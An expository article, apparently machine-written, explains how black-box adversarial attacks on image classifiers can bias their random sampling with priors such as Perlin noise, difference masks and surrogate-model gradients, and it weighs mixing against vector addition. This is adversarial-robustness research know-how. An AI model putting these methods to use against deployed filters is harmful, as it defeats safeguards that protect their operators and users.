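# Biasing the sampling of black-box adversarial attacks with prior knowledge: the method and its risks

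## How black-box attacks search, and why blind sampling wastes queries

A black-box adversarial attack tries to make an image classifier give a wrong answer by sending it slightly altered images and reading its answers. The person running the attack, here called the tester, cannot look inside the classifier, so the attack's success depends on which altered images the tester sends. The simplest methods choose them at random. Better ones use knowledge of photographs, similar classifiers or the answers so far to bias the random choice towards alterations that are more likely to work.

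An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In a typical case from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), a neural network correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat", then labels it "bus" after small changes to the pixel values. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a specific wrong label that the tester chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and their success is more informative, because an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from "Egyptian cat" to "Persian cat", as *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) points out.

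A norm measures how slightly an image has been altered. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the tester alters it by adding another list of the same length. The ℓ∞ norm of an alteration is the size of its largest entry, so a limit of 0.05 lets the tester change every number by up to a twentieth of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Changing every number by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √268,203, or 25.89, which Brunner and colleagues used as their threshold for success.

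The *tested classifier* is the model under attack, which the tester can only query. Each query sends one input and returns one answer. The answer contains a score for every class under *score-based* access, but only the name of the top class under *label-only* access (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"). A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate its outputs and gradients from them.

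The *query budget* is the number of inputs the tester may send per image. It can be limited by time, rate limits or money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image filter that then charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, a million-query attack on a single photograph would cost about $2,400.

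### Estimating a gradient from scores

With scores, the tester can treat the attack as a climb. The tester first picks a loss function L, a number computed from the scores that grows as the classifier moves away from the right answer. The gradient of L at an image x is the list of 268,203 slopes, one for each number in the image, and altering the image along the gradient raises the loss fastest. A white-box attacker computes it directly. A black-box tester has to measure it, and the basic measurement is a finite difference. Take a direction v of length 1 and a small step δ, query the image before and after the step, and compute

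(L(x + δv) − L(x)) / δ ≈ ∇L(x) · v

The right-hand side is the slope of the loss in the direction v. The step size δ needs some tuning, because rounding error and noise obscure the change in loss when δ is very small, and a large δ no longer gives the slope at x.

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to measure it one colour value at a time. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) count 268,204 queries for this on Inception-v3, a widely used classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Those queries give only one gradient, and an attack takes many steps.

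Ilyas and colleagues used random patterns that cover the whole image instead of single pixels, a method called natural evolution strategies, or NES. At each step the tester draws 25 patterns of Gaussian noise, in which every number comes independently from a bell curve. The tester adds each pattern to the image for one query and subtracts it for another, making 50 queries in all. The tester then multiplies each pattern by the difference between its two scores for the wanted class and averages the results, which gives a direction that should raise that score. The tester moves every colour value a fixed amount in that direction, pulls back any value that is now more than 0.05 from the original, and repeats the process. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, with a random target class for each, the method succeeded on 99.2%. The median attack took 11,550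 queries, or 231 steps.

A cruder variant makes no estimate. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives it as a one-line rule: the attacker draws a pattern, keeps it if the score moves the right way, and otherwise discards it.

### The Boundary Attack

Neither procedure works directly when the classifier returns only a label, because a small change to an image usually leaves the label unchanged. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, then moving it towards the original in small steps.

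1. *Start.* For a targeted attack, take a photograph that the classifier assigns to the target class. For an untargeted one, fill an image with random pixel values, and redraw until the label differs from that of the original.
2. *Step sideways.* Draw an independent Gaussian number for every colour value. Scale the resulting pattern to a small fraction δ of the current distance to the original, and project it so that the new image lies at the same distance from the original as the old one. Query it. If the answer no longer meets the goal, discard the step and draw again.
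3. *Step inwards.* If the answer still meets the goal, move the image towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance and query again. Keep the new image if the classifier still gets it wrong.
4. *Adjust the steps.* On a scale small enough for the boundary between two classes to look flat, about half of all sideways steps should land on the wrong-class side. If far fewer do, shrink δ; if half or more do, enlarge it. Treat ε in the same way, according to how often inward steps succeed. The search has converged when ε has shrunk to nearly nothing.

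The attack searches by stepping sideways. When a sideways step happens to move the image deeper into the wrong-class region, the attack has room for its next step towards the original image.

On ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the attack's median final alteration was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's well-known white-box attack and slightly larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box attack. But Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, whereas DeepFool ran the network forwards about 7 times and backwards 37 times. Many of those queries only refine the result, and the alteration becomes hard for people to see far sooner. Still, when Brunner and colleagues ran the attack against Inception-v3 with random target classes and a budget of 15,000 queries, it met their ℓ2 threshold on only 1% of images after 500 queries, 10% after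 2,500 and 33% at the end. They had already retuned the step sizes for short runs and started each search from the nearest available image of the target class, so the original version would, if anything, have done worse.

### What a random direction is worth

Both searches draw their directions blindly, and in 268,203 dimensions a blind draw is almost always nearly useless. The cosine of the angle between the drawn direction and the true gradient measures how useful the direction is. It is 1 if the two coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. With scores, only the cosine's absolute value matters, because if the cosine is negative, the tester sees the score fall and steps the other way.

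If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, its cosine with a random direction is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.002 for d = 268,203. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives the exact density of this coordinate, which is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). For d this large, it is nearly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and a cosine beyond 0.01 in either direction occurs less than once in four million draws.

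*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that, for a smooth function, the improvement a single well-chosen step can guarantee is proportional to the squared cosine between the step and the gradient. A step in a random direction therefore guarantees, on average, only 1/268,203 of the improvement that a step along the true gradient would, which is much less than a cosine of 0.002 suggests.

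Measuring more directions before each step does not solve this problem. With q random directions at right angles to one another, the best estimate has an expected squared cosine of q/d. A cosine of 0.1 takes about 2,700 directions, and a cosine of 0.5 about 67,000. The improvement per step and the number of queries per step both grow in proportion to q, so the total number of queries in Cheng and colleagues' bound does not depend on q. Their full convergence bound also assumes a convex function, and a neural network's loss is not convex, so the bound is only a guide for real classifiers. The tester can still choose when to use extra queries for accuracy. *AutoZOOM* (2018) describes an attack that averages over several directions only after its first success, to refine the image.

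By this calculation, the 25 patterns in each NES step give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.01. Such a poor estimate can still help an attack because the classifiers are so fragile. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested this by setting a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and leaving the others to chance; one step of size 0.05 along the result fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. An attack can therefore succeed with a bad estimate of the gradient, but it needs more steps, which use up the query budget.

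A tester who sees only labels needs more queries, mostly to find the boundary between two classes and stay on it, or to estimate a score where the classifier gives none. Once an image is right at the boundary, labels are only slightly less useful than scores. One label shows which side of the boundary a nearby point falls on, and so whether the slope in that direction is positive or negative. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *QEBA* that 100 such queries on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) give an expected cosine of about 0.02 between the estimated and true gradients. Full scores would give √(100/150,528), or about 0.026. Ilyas and colleagues estimated each missing score by sending 50 randomly jittered copies of an image, and their label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries. Their attack using only the top class's score had needed 49,624, and sending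 50 copies for each of those queries would bring the total to about 2.5 million.

### The limit for a tester who knows nothing

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that a cleverer way of combining the answers could do almost no better than averaging them.

Suppose the tester has measured the slope in k directions. If the directions are the rows of a matrix A and the unknown gradient is g, the measured slopes are y = Ag. With 100 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements perfectly. Least squares picks the shortest of them, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y, which keeps the part of the gradient that the queries have revealed and assumes the rest is zero. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry invoke a theorem that, of all estimates that agree with the measurements, this one varies least and so has the smallest error. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same vector has as large a cosine with the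 true gradient as the measurements allow.

The NES average is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate. Up to scaling, it equals Aᵀy, which is the least-squares formula without the middle factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. That factor has little effect because random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular to one another. For 100 random directions in 268,203 dimensions, leaving it out changes the result by about four per cent. This near-perpendicularity is a better argument than the formal bound in *Prior Convictions*, which is too loose to guarantee anything for 100 queries in 300,000 dimensions. The gap it allows there is 5/4 of the gradient's squared length, which is more than the least-squares estimate could score in total.

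Blind sampling is optimal only if the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. In that case, no set of directions is better than any other on average, and q queries capture an expected q/d of the gradient's squared length whichever directions the tester picks. To get more from the same number of queries, the tester has to know something about where the gradient points before querying. Even rough knowledge can help a lot. A single direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 is as useful as 2,700 random ones.

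The *proposal distribution* is the probability distribution from which an attack draws its next candidate alteration. In the unmodified Boundary Attack it is independent Gaussian noise, which on an image looks like the static of an untuned television. A *prior* is any knowledge, held before a query, about which alterations are likely to work. One example is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. This counts as a prior because Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that neighbouring entries of the gradient tend to be similar too. They used it in an attack built on bandit optimisation, a technique for learning from the outcome of each choice.

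A *sampling bias* is the change that a prior makes to the proposal distribution. Brunner and colleagues combined three such biases in the Boundary Attack. One replaced static-like noise with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy pattern from computer graphics, so that the attack sampled broad blotches more often than speckle. Another used a *surrogate model*, which is a model that the tester fully controls and uses in place of the tested classifier. They used the publicly available Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate for Inception-v3, a related model. The tester can compute the surrogate's gradient for any image without querying the tested classifier, and then sample more often from directions near that gradient.

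## The general recipe: where to put the knowledge and how strongly

A tester can add a prior to any attack that draws its candidates at random. The steps are the same whether the prior concerns photographs, similar classifiers or earlier answers.

1. *State the belief* as a claim about which alterations work on the tested classifier.
2. *Check the claim* on a model the tester controls, where queries are free.
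3. *Choose where the belief enters*: the starting point, the average direction of the draws, their spread, the set of alterations the attack may use, or the step size.
4. *Choose how to combine it with the blind draw*: replace the blind draw, alternate with it, or add a fixed vector to it.
5. *Set the bias weight*, which fixes how strongly the belief shifts the draw.
6. *Keep an unbiased control run* on the same images, with the same budget.

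How an attack incorporates prior knowledge largely determines how much a false belief can harm the search. If half the draws ignore the belief, it can at most double the expected number of queries, but if it shapes every draw, it can stop the search altogether.

### Stating the belief and checking it

The tester can test the claim that smooth alterations change the classifier's answer more often than speckled alterations of the same size. The fact that photographs are smooth is not by itself a claim about attacks.

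Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested a belief of this type before using it. They suspected that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most within photographs. They cut 1,000 ImageNet photographs into small square blocks and wrote each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. They then added noise to one pattern at a time, recorded how much the loss rose, and compared these sensitivities with how much each pattern varied between blocks of the unaltered photographs.

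For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the brightness channel and the two colour channels. For a WideResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the correlation was 0.70 for brightness but −0.17 and −0.41 for colour. For ResNet-50, it was 0.91 and 0.96 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness. Liu and colleagues describe the ResNet-50 correlation as strong, but it is strong only in the colour channels. The weak brightness correlation matters because they found all three models far more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

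The attack built on this belief still started much closer to ResNet-50's decision boundary than competing attacks did, so the correlation was a poor predictor of whether the belief would help. A more direct check is to produce one batch of alterations with the belief and one without, scale all the alterations to the same size, and compare how often each batch changes the controlled model's answer.

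A good result on one controlled model can also mislead. Liu and colleagues aimed the sampling at the exact patterns to which one model was most sensitive. This did only slightly better than using general image statistics when the tested classifier matched that model, and much worse when it did not. Checking the prior on several models with different designs reduces the risk of fitting it to one of them.

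The check and the prior may also take a lot of work that query counts don't include. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many attacks with priors depend on a surrogate similar to the tested classifier, or on extra training to construct the prior.

### Where the belief can enter

The *starting point* is usually the safest place to use a belief, because the tester quickly learns whether it was right and a mistake sets the attack back only once. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) chose a starting point this way to shorten the Boundary Attack, which otherwise starts from a whole photograph of the target class. They believed that a few small regions, such as an animal's eyes and nose, determine most of a classifier's output. If so, pasting those regions onto the original image should produce the target label while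 leaving most of the original intact.

One attack chose its starting image by using a surrogate model to mark the important pixels in photographs of the target class. It smoothed the marks into connected patches, then made 50 candidates by resizing the patches at random and placing them at random over the original image. It queried the candidates in order of their distance from the original and started from the first one that the classifier gave the target label. It usually found one within ten queries.

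The test used 1,000 ImageNet images with random target labels, and Inception-v3 as the tested classifier. A biased Boundary Attack needed a median of 5,485 queries when it started from the closest available photograph of the target class. With the pasted start, it needed 1,541, or 72% fewer, and its success rate after 500 queries rose from 4% to 29%. The 81% reduction that Diehl and colleagues headline comes from a further run, with a median of 1,028 queries, in which they also retuned the attack's settings for the new starts. They did not report the new settings with the old starts, so 72% is a better measure of the starting point's effect.

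If the belief is wrong, the tester loses at most 50 queries out of a budget of 15,000 and can fall back on a whole photograph. In this test, a pasted start worked for every image. However, the success criterion makes the method look better than it is, because some pasted images were already within the ℓ2 limit before the attack refined them, including one that took a single query. Diehl and colleagues themselves argue that an image which visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial.

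A starting direction can also be built from the image alone, without any queries. Liu and colleagues drew noise in which each wave pattern varied as much as it did in the photograph, then kept only the sign of the resulting change at each colour value. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.362 for the direction of a random image from another class. They also built a second direction from coloured squares, which did slightly better on models trained to resist attacks. The attack then continued from whichever direction had the closer boundary.

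A belief about the *mean direction* shifts every sample the same way, as when Brunner and colleagues biased the Boundary Attack with a surrogate's gradient. The shift improves almost every candidate if the belief is right and makes almost every candidate worse if it is wrong. A search that only keeps or discards candidates cannot use the failures.

Sometimes the tester has reason to search along a line without knowing which way to go. Such a belief can change the *covariance* of the draws, which describes how widely they spread in each direction, and leave their average at zero. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, developed this approach for optimisation problems in which the true gradient is unavailable but rough substitutes exist. With w as the bias weight, their covariance matrix is

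Σ = ((1 − w)/n) I + (w/k) UUᵀ

Here n is the number of values in the input, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of U are k guiding directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Each draw is the sum of blind noise, with an average squared length of 1 − w, and noise within the guiding directions, with an average squared length of w. A draw and its opposite are equally likely. When the tester combines pairs of opposite draws into a gradient estimate, the average estimate is proportional to Σ times the true gradient. This average never points more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the bias "safe".

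Even a safe bias wastes a share w of each draw's squared length if the guiding directions are all at right angles to the gradient. By the squared-cosine rule of the previous section, w = 0.5 then halves the value of a typical measurement and roughly doubles the number of queries.

Restricting the draws to a *subspace* is a stronger commitment. Suppose the attack uses only m of the d available dimensions, and these contain a share s of the gradient's squared length. A random direction within the subspace then has an average squared cosine of s/m with the gradient, instead of 1/d, so the restriction helps if s is greater than m/d. For example, if a sixteenth of the dimensions contained half of the gradient's squared length, each measurement would be eight times as useful. But the attack can never use an alteration outside the subspace, however many queries the tester sends, and if s is close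 to zero, there may be no alteration inside it that works.

The subspace can consist of learned features instead of pixels. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* describes an attack called DifAttack that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into features and reconstructs them. Its developers trained the autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that carry the attack from those that carry the image's appearance. The attack then searches over the adversarial features while holding the visual ones fixed.

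A change in spread can accidentally become a restriction. Brunner and colleagues multiply each entry of a sideways step by the difference between the current image and the original at that pixel, so that the attack searches more where the images differ. Where they are identical, the multiplier is zero and the attack cannot change the pixel. Diehl and colleagues wanted this effect because it lets the attack concentrate on the pasted patch, but it also makes it harder for a tester to recover from a badly placed patch.

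Finally, a belief can set the *step size*. If the belief is wrong, the attack takes longer, but no direction is ruled out. The recommended sideways and inward steps in the original Boundary Attack code are both 1% of the distance to the original. Brunner and colleagues expected larger sideways steps and smaller inward ones to work better in a short attack, and chose 5% and 0.2%. They also replaced the original rule for adjusting the steps, because its success statistics were too noisy in runs of under 15,000 queries. Their rule shrinks both steps as failures accumulate and restores them after a success or 50 consecutive failures. The attack moved faster early on but wasted queries after about 10,000, when it kept returning to steps that had become too large.

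### Restricting, mixing and adding

A tester can combine a biased distribution with the blind one in three common ways. *Restricting* draws every candidate from the biased distribution. *Mixing* draws a share w of the candidates from it and the rest blindly. *Adding* draws every candidate blindly, then shifts each one by the same vector.

Suppose that a blind query succeeds with probability 0.001 and a biased query with probability 0.01. Blind search takes 1,000 queries on average, and fully biased search takes 100. If half the draws are biased, the average chance of success is

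0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0055

and the expected number of queries is 1/0.0055, or about 182. If the prior turns out to be useless, in the sense that biased draws never succeed, the blind half still gives a chance of 0.0005 per query, and the expected number is 2,000. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Share of biased draws (w) | Expected queries if the prior works | Expected queries if biased draws never succeed |
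|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 526 | 1,111 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | the search never ends |

However bad the prior is, the blind draws still succeed with probability (1 − w) × 0.001 per query, so mixing can slow the search by a factor of at most 1/(1 − w) compared with blind sampling. Raising w from 0.9 to 1 saves only ten queries if the prior is good, and it removes this limit on the slowdown if the prior is bad.

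When the number of queries is fixed, a useless prior makes more attacks fail instead of making them take longer. Within 1,000 queries, a blind search succeeds 63% of the time. A half-biased search succeeds 99.6% of the time if the prior works and 39% if it is useless.

The limit is exact for independent draws towards one goal, such as the next accepted step. Over a whole attack, an accepted biased step also changes where later draws start and could lead to a worse part of the image space. A tester who wants the guarantee for the whole attack can run a blind and a biased search side by side and split the queries between them.

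### The same protection in statistics

Statisticians use a similar mixture to protect *importance sampling*. This method estimates an average under one distribution from draws made under a second, usually to see more of some rare but important event. Each draw's weight is its probability density under the first distribution divided by its density under the second. If the second distribution almost never produces an outcome that matters under the first, a rare draw of that outcome gets an enormous weight and can ruin the estimate.

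Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a share λ of the samples from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ. When the weights are normalised to sum to 1, the variance in large samples is at most 1/λ times that of ordinary sampling. His λ corresponds to the unbiased share here, 1 − w, and his limit has the same form as the one for mixed attacks.

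Hesterberg illustrated the trade-off by using 40 draws from a normal distribution to estimate the probability of a value above 2.326, which is 1%. Moving all the draws towards that region cut the mean squared error from 2.475 to 0.068 squared percentage points. But the same draws made the simplest weighted estimate of the distribution's mean much worse, raising its error from 0.025 to about 16. Leaving a tenth of the draws unbiased reduced that error to 0.096 and hardly affected the rare-event estimate, whose error was 0.075.

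Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, extended the protection to the case where the biased distribution is the good one. They combined mixtures with control variates, which are quantities whose true averages are known and can be used to correct an estimate. According to He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, the result is essentially never worse than using only the draws that came from the best distribution in the mixture. Owen and Zhou's method needs control variates to achieve this when estimating an average. An attack that needs only one success gets equivalent protection without them, because a failed draw uses one query but doesn't spoil a successful one. If each draw comes from the biased distribution with probability w, the expected number of queries is at most 1/(1 − w) times that of a blind search and at most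 1/w times that of a fully biased one.

With w = 0.5, the attack therefore takes at most twice as long as the better of the two. In importance sampling, He and Owen find that equal shares also minimise worst-case regret, though they consider this too cautious for mixtures of many distributions.

The mixture's *support*, the set of alterations it can produce, must still include those that work. This corresponds to He and Owen's requirement that the sampling probability be positive wherever the quantity being averaged is non-zero. Adding blind draws in the full image space meets this condition, but mixing two restricted distributions may not.

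### Why adding a vector gives no such guarantee

Adding a vector looks like a gentler version of mixing, since each candidate still contains random noise. In the biased Boundary Attack, Brunner and colleagues combine a random direction r with the surrogate's direction p, both of length 1, to get

candidate = (1 − w) r + w p

They advise a weight of at most 0.5, and write that the samples "still cover the rest of the search space", though at a lower resolution. The space has so many dimensions that the samples cover little of it in practice.

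Let c be the cosine of the angle between r and p. The candidate's component along p is (1 − w)c + w. Since c is at least −1, this component is at least 2w − 1. So if w is at least 0.5, no candidate can point against the prior.

Even a fairly small weight makes it very unlikely that a candidate will point against the prior. With w = 0.1, this happens only if c is below about −0.111. In 268,203 dimensions, c has a standard deviation of about 0.0019, so such a draw would be some 57 standard deviations from the average. Every direction is still possible in principle, but no tester will ever see such a draw. For about one draw in six to point against the prior, w would have to be about 0.002.

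Whether this matters depends on the prior's alignment α, the cosine between its direction and the tested classifier's true gradient. On a flat boundary, a blind sideways step succeeds half the time. If the gradient points towards the wrong-class side, with α = −0.1 and w = 0.1, the added vector contributes −0.01 along the gradient. The random part has a standard deviation of only 0.0017 in that direction, so the chance that it outweighs the added vector and the step succeeds is about four in a billion. Mixing with the same weight would keep the success rate at 45% or higher, because nine-tenths of the draws would still be blind.

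When the prior points the right way, the same arithmetic helps the tester just as strongly. With α = 0.1, almost every shifted candidate then lands on the right side. If the prior is uninformative, with a cosine near zero, adding a small amount of it does little harm. Brunner and colleagues likewise expected that a surrogate with low transferability, one whose weaknesses the tested classifier hardly shares, would only slow the attack. They also warn that a high weight on a misleading gradient would make the attack less efficient. A prior that consistently points the wrong way can do much more harm than that, even at a low weight.

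When the model returns scores, the tester can correct a direction with the wrong sign by stepping the opposite way. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) also includes the surrogate's direction in every draw, and uses the measured change in loss to reverse it where necessary. The Boundary Attack discards failed candidates instead of reversing them, but the tester can still get a mixture's protection against a misleading vector by adding the vector to only some of the draws.

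### Setting the weight

Attacks define the bias weight in different ways, so their values are not directly comparable. In a mixture, w = 0.1 means that one draw in ten is biased. In vector addition, it gives every candidate a cosine of about 0.11 with the prior, more than 50 times the typical cosine of a blind draw. Cheng, Dong and colleagues use a weight λ, the share of a draw's squared length that lies along the prior. On that scale, blind sampling corresponds to λ = 1/268,203 for an image of this size, and w = 0.1 in vector addition corresponds to λ = 0.012. A tester who copies a weight from another attack must first check what it measures.

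If the tester knew how well the prior aligned with the gradient, the best weight would often be all or nothing. Maheswaranathan and colleagues derive this for gradient estimates that use one pair of queries and aim to minimize expected squared error. For a single guiding direction in 268,203 dimensions, their formulas put all the weight on blind search if the direction's absolute cosine with the gradient is below 0.0019, and all of it on the prior if that value is above 0.0043. A mixture is best only between those two values. This criterion would therefore put all the weight on a surrogate that is hardly better than chance.

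But that result minimises the error of only one estimate, and it assumes that the tester knows the cosine. A prior can be good at the start of an attack and bad later, and a search confined to it then has no other directions to try. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set w to 0.5 in all their experiments because the cosine is usually unknown. Cheng, Dong and colleagues estimate the cosine from queries and use that estimate to calculate the best weight.

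For a mixture, the tester can choose the share of biased draws based on confidence in the prior. In the example above, suppose the prior is equally likely to work as hoped or to be useless. Biasing half the draws then takes an average of 1,091 queries, which is worse than blind search. The best share is one-sixth, which takes an average of 800. If the tester is 90% confident in the prior, the best share rises to four-ninths and the average falls to 360. These figures depend on the assumed tenfold gain, but they show that a moderately promising prior deserves less weight than its possible gain suggests.

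A trial run can replace some of this guesswork. Hesterberg usually took between a tenth and a half of the draws from the original distribution, with more for difficult problems, and also suggested choosing the share from a trial study. *Two-stage importance sampling with mixture proposals* (Li, Tan and Chen, 2013) likewise uses a pilot sample to set the proportions before the main run. For an attack, the tester can run the pilot on a few spare images and then fix w, or let the attack adjust w as the answers arrive.

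Label-only attacks have often lacked such a procedure. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, criticise Brunner and colleagues' method and two later ones for setting the prior's coefficient by experiment instead of deriving it. They argue that these methods do not adequately handle a prior far from the true gradient. The geometry of vector addition supports that criticism, since the prior can dominate the sample even when its weight looks cautious.

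### Keeping an unbiased control run

The control run is the same attack without the bias. It uses the same images, target labels, starting points, step-size rules and query budget, so any difference in results comes from the bias or from chance. If the belief concerns the starting point, the control uses the ordinary start and keeps everything else the same. Diehl and colleagues' 72% comparison meets this standard, but their 81% comparison changes two things.

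Published results are a poor substitute for running the unbiased attack as a control. The unbiased Boundary Attack that Brunner and colleagues ran seemed to do better than in earlier papers, perhaps because of their starting points or settings. If they had compared their biased attack with those earlier results, they would have wrongly credited the biases with part of that improvement.

The tester should also compare the two runs image by image, because a bias that helps on average can still hurt on some images. Brunner and colleagues show a photograph of a cello for which the surrogate's gradient, used alone, seems to have made the result worse, although it raised the success rate across all 1,000 images from 33% to 38%. If queries are scarce, the tester can run both versions on a random sample of the images and use the better one for the rest.

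## A worked case: three biases in the Boundary Attack

*Guessing Smart*, which Brunner and colleagues released in December 2018 and published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2019, is a well-documented early example of this recipe. It keeps the Boundary Attack's loop of sideways and inward steps and changes only the step sizes and the distribution of the sideways steps. Brunner and colleagues made three changes to that distribution and could switch each one on or off to measure its effect.

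The numbers below are out of date. The tested classifier, Inception-v3, dates from 2015, and Ma and colleagues report that their 2025 surrogate-based attack beats 11 other methods.

In the formulas, x is the current image, x₀ is the original, and D = x − x₀ is the difference the attack is meant to shrink. A blind sideways step starts from a pattern s of Gaussian noise.

### Perlin noise in place of static

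The first bias rests on the belief that smooth alterations work better than speckled ones. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), Brunner and Diehl trace this belief to a 2017 contest. The winners had defended their classifiers with denoisers and random transformations, which remove fine detail from an image before it reaches the classifier. Such a filter would remove most of a speckled alteration but let a broad blotch through.

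Brunner and colleagues drew blotches with Perlin noise, which Ken Perlin developed in 1983 because he found computer-generated pictures too machine-like.

1. Lay a coarse grid over the image and put an arrow of length 1, pointing in a random direction, at every grid corner.
2. For each pixel, find the four corners of its grid cell. Multiply each corner's arrow by the offset from that corner to the pixel (a dot product), which gives four numbers a, b, c and e.
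3. Blend the four numbers according to the pixel's position in the cell.

If the pixel lies a fraction u of the way across its cell and a fraction v of the way down, the blended value is

n = (1 − f(v)) [(1 − f(u)) a + f(u) b] + f(v) [(1 − f(u)) c + f(u) e], with f(t) = 3t² − 2t³

Here a and b belong to the two upper corners, and c and e to the two lower ones. The function f rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so the pattern has no visible seams where cells meet. In Perlin's original program, a shuffled table of 256 integers determines which arrow each corner gets. Reshuffling the table gives a new pattern, and the attack does this for every draw.

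The grid spacing sets the size of the blotches. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, Brunner and colleagues used a frequency of 5, which puts about five cells across the image, each about 13 pixels wide. A few dozen arrows determine the pattern for all 4,096 pixels, so the attack searches a far smaller set of alterations than it would with static.

Every sideways step comes from the Perlin distribution, so this is a restriction rather than a mixture. The inward step shrinks the whole difference D, including its fine detail, by the same factor. If we ignore the clipping of colour values at 0 and 1, every image that the attack can reach with Perlin noise alone is therefore the original plus a faded copy of the starting difference and smooth blotches. The attack cannot fade the fine detail of the starting photograph in one area without fading it everywhere.

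Perlin noise also seems to get more candidates accepted. Brunner and colleagues often saw the attack fail 50 times in a row and reset its step sizes when it used blind noise, but this happened very rarely with Perlin noise.

### A mask made from the remaining difference

A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class, and parts of that photograph may already resemble the original. Changing those parts mostly adds distance that the attack must later remove. The second bias therefore concentrates the search on pixels that still differ. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the masked pattern is

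s′ = M ⊙ s, where M = |x − x₀|

The attack then scales s′ to the intended step length. Suppose an object covering a tenth of the image differs from the original by 0.4 at each colour value, while the background differs by only 0.02. The mask makes the noise 20 times as large on the object as elsewhere, or 400 times as large when squared. About 98% of the step's squared length then falls on the object, so the search has close to a tenth as many dimensions as before.

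The mask needs no queries and no second model, but how much it concentrates the search depends on the starting image. If the two photographs differ by about the same amount everywhere, M is nearly constant and the mask has almost no effect. Brunner and colleagues show the opposite extreme, where photographs of a snowplough and a retriever have similar backgrounds and the mask alone halves the final distance.

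### A surrogate's gradient, projected and added

The third bias uses a surrogate model's gradient g, computed at the current image, as a guess at the direction that makes the target label more likely. A raw gradient usually points partly towards or away from the original image. A sideways step must keep its distance from the original, so the attack first removes that part. With u = D/‖D‖ for the direction from the original to the current image, the projected gradient is

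p = (g − (g · u)u) / ‖g − (g · u)u‖

The attack then adds p to a random sideways direction r with weight w, using the vector-addition formula from the previous section. When all three biases are on, r comes from a masked Perlin pattern.

A simpler way to use a surrogate is to attack it directly and hope that the result also fools the tested classifier. This is called a transfer attack. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who entered the 2018 challenge described below, used surrogates in roughly this way. They report in Brendel and colleagues' chapter that their method did very well on untargeted attacks but often found no image with the chosen target label. A bad surrogate can slow or stop the Boundary Attack's progress, but the attack always keeps an image with the target label, so it still has one to return.

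### What each bias added

Brunner and colleagues measured the three biases with the targeted, label-only test on Inception-v3 that they had used for the blind attack, keeping the same 1,000 ImageNet images, query budget and ℓ2 threshold.

| Biases switched on | Success within 15,000 queries |
|---|---:|
| None | 33% |
| Surrogate gradient | 38% |
| Mask | 44% |
| Perlin noise | 57% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 80% |
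| All three | 85% |

Perlin noise is the most useful single bias, and it needs no knowledge of any classifier. Part of its lead over blind noise may come from the step-size rule, because blind noise kept triggering the reset after 50 failures. A rule better suited to blind noise might have narrowed the gap.

Perlin noise alone added 24 percentage points and the mask alone added 11. Together they reached 80%, well above the 68% expected if their separate gains had simply added up.

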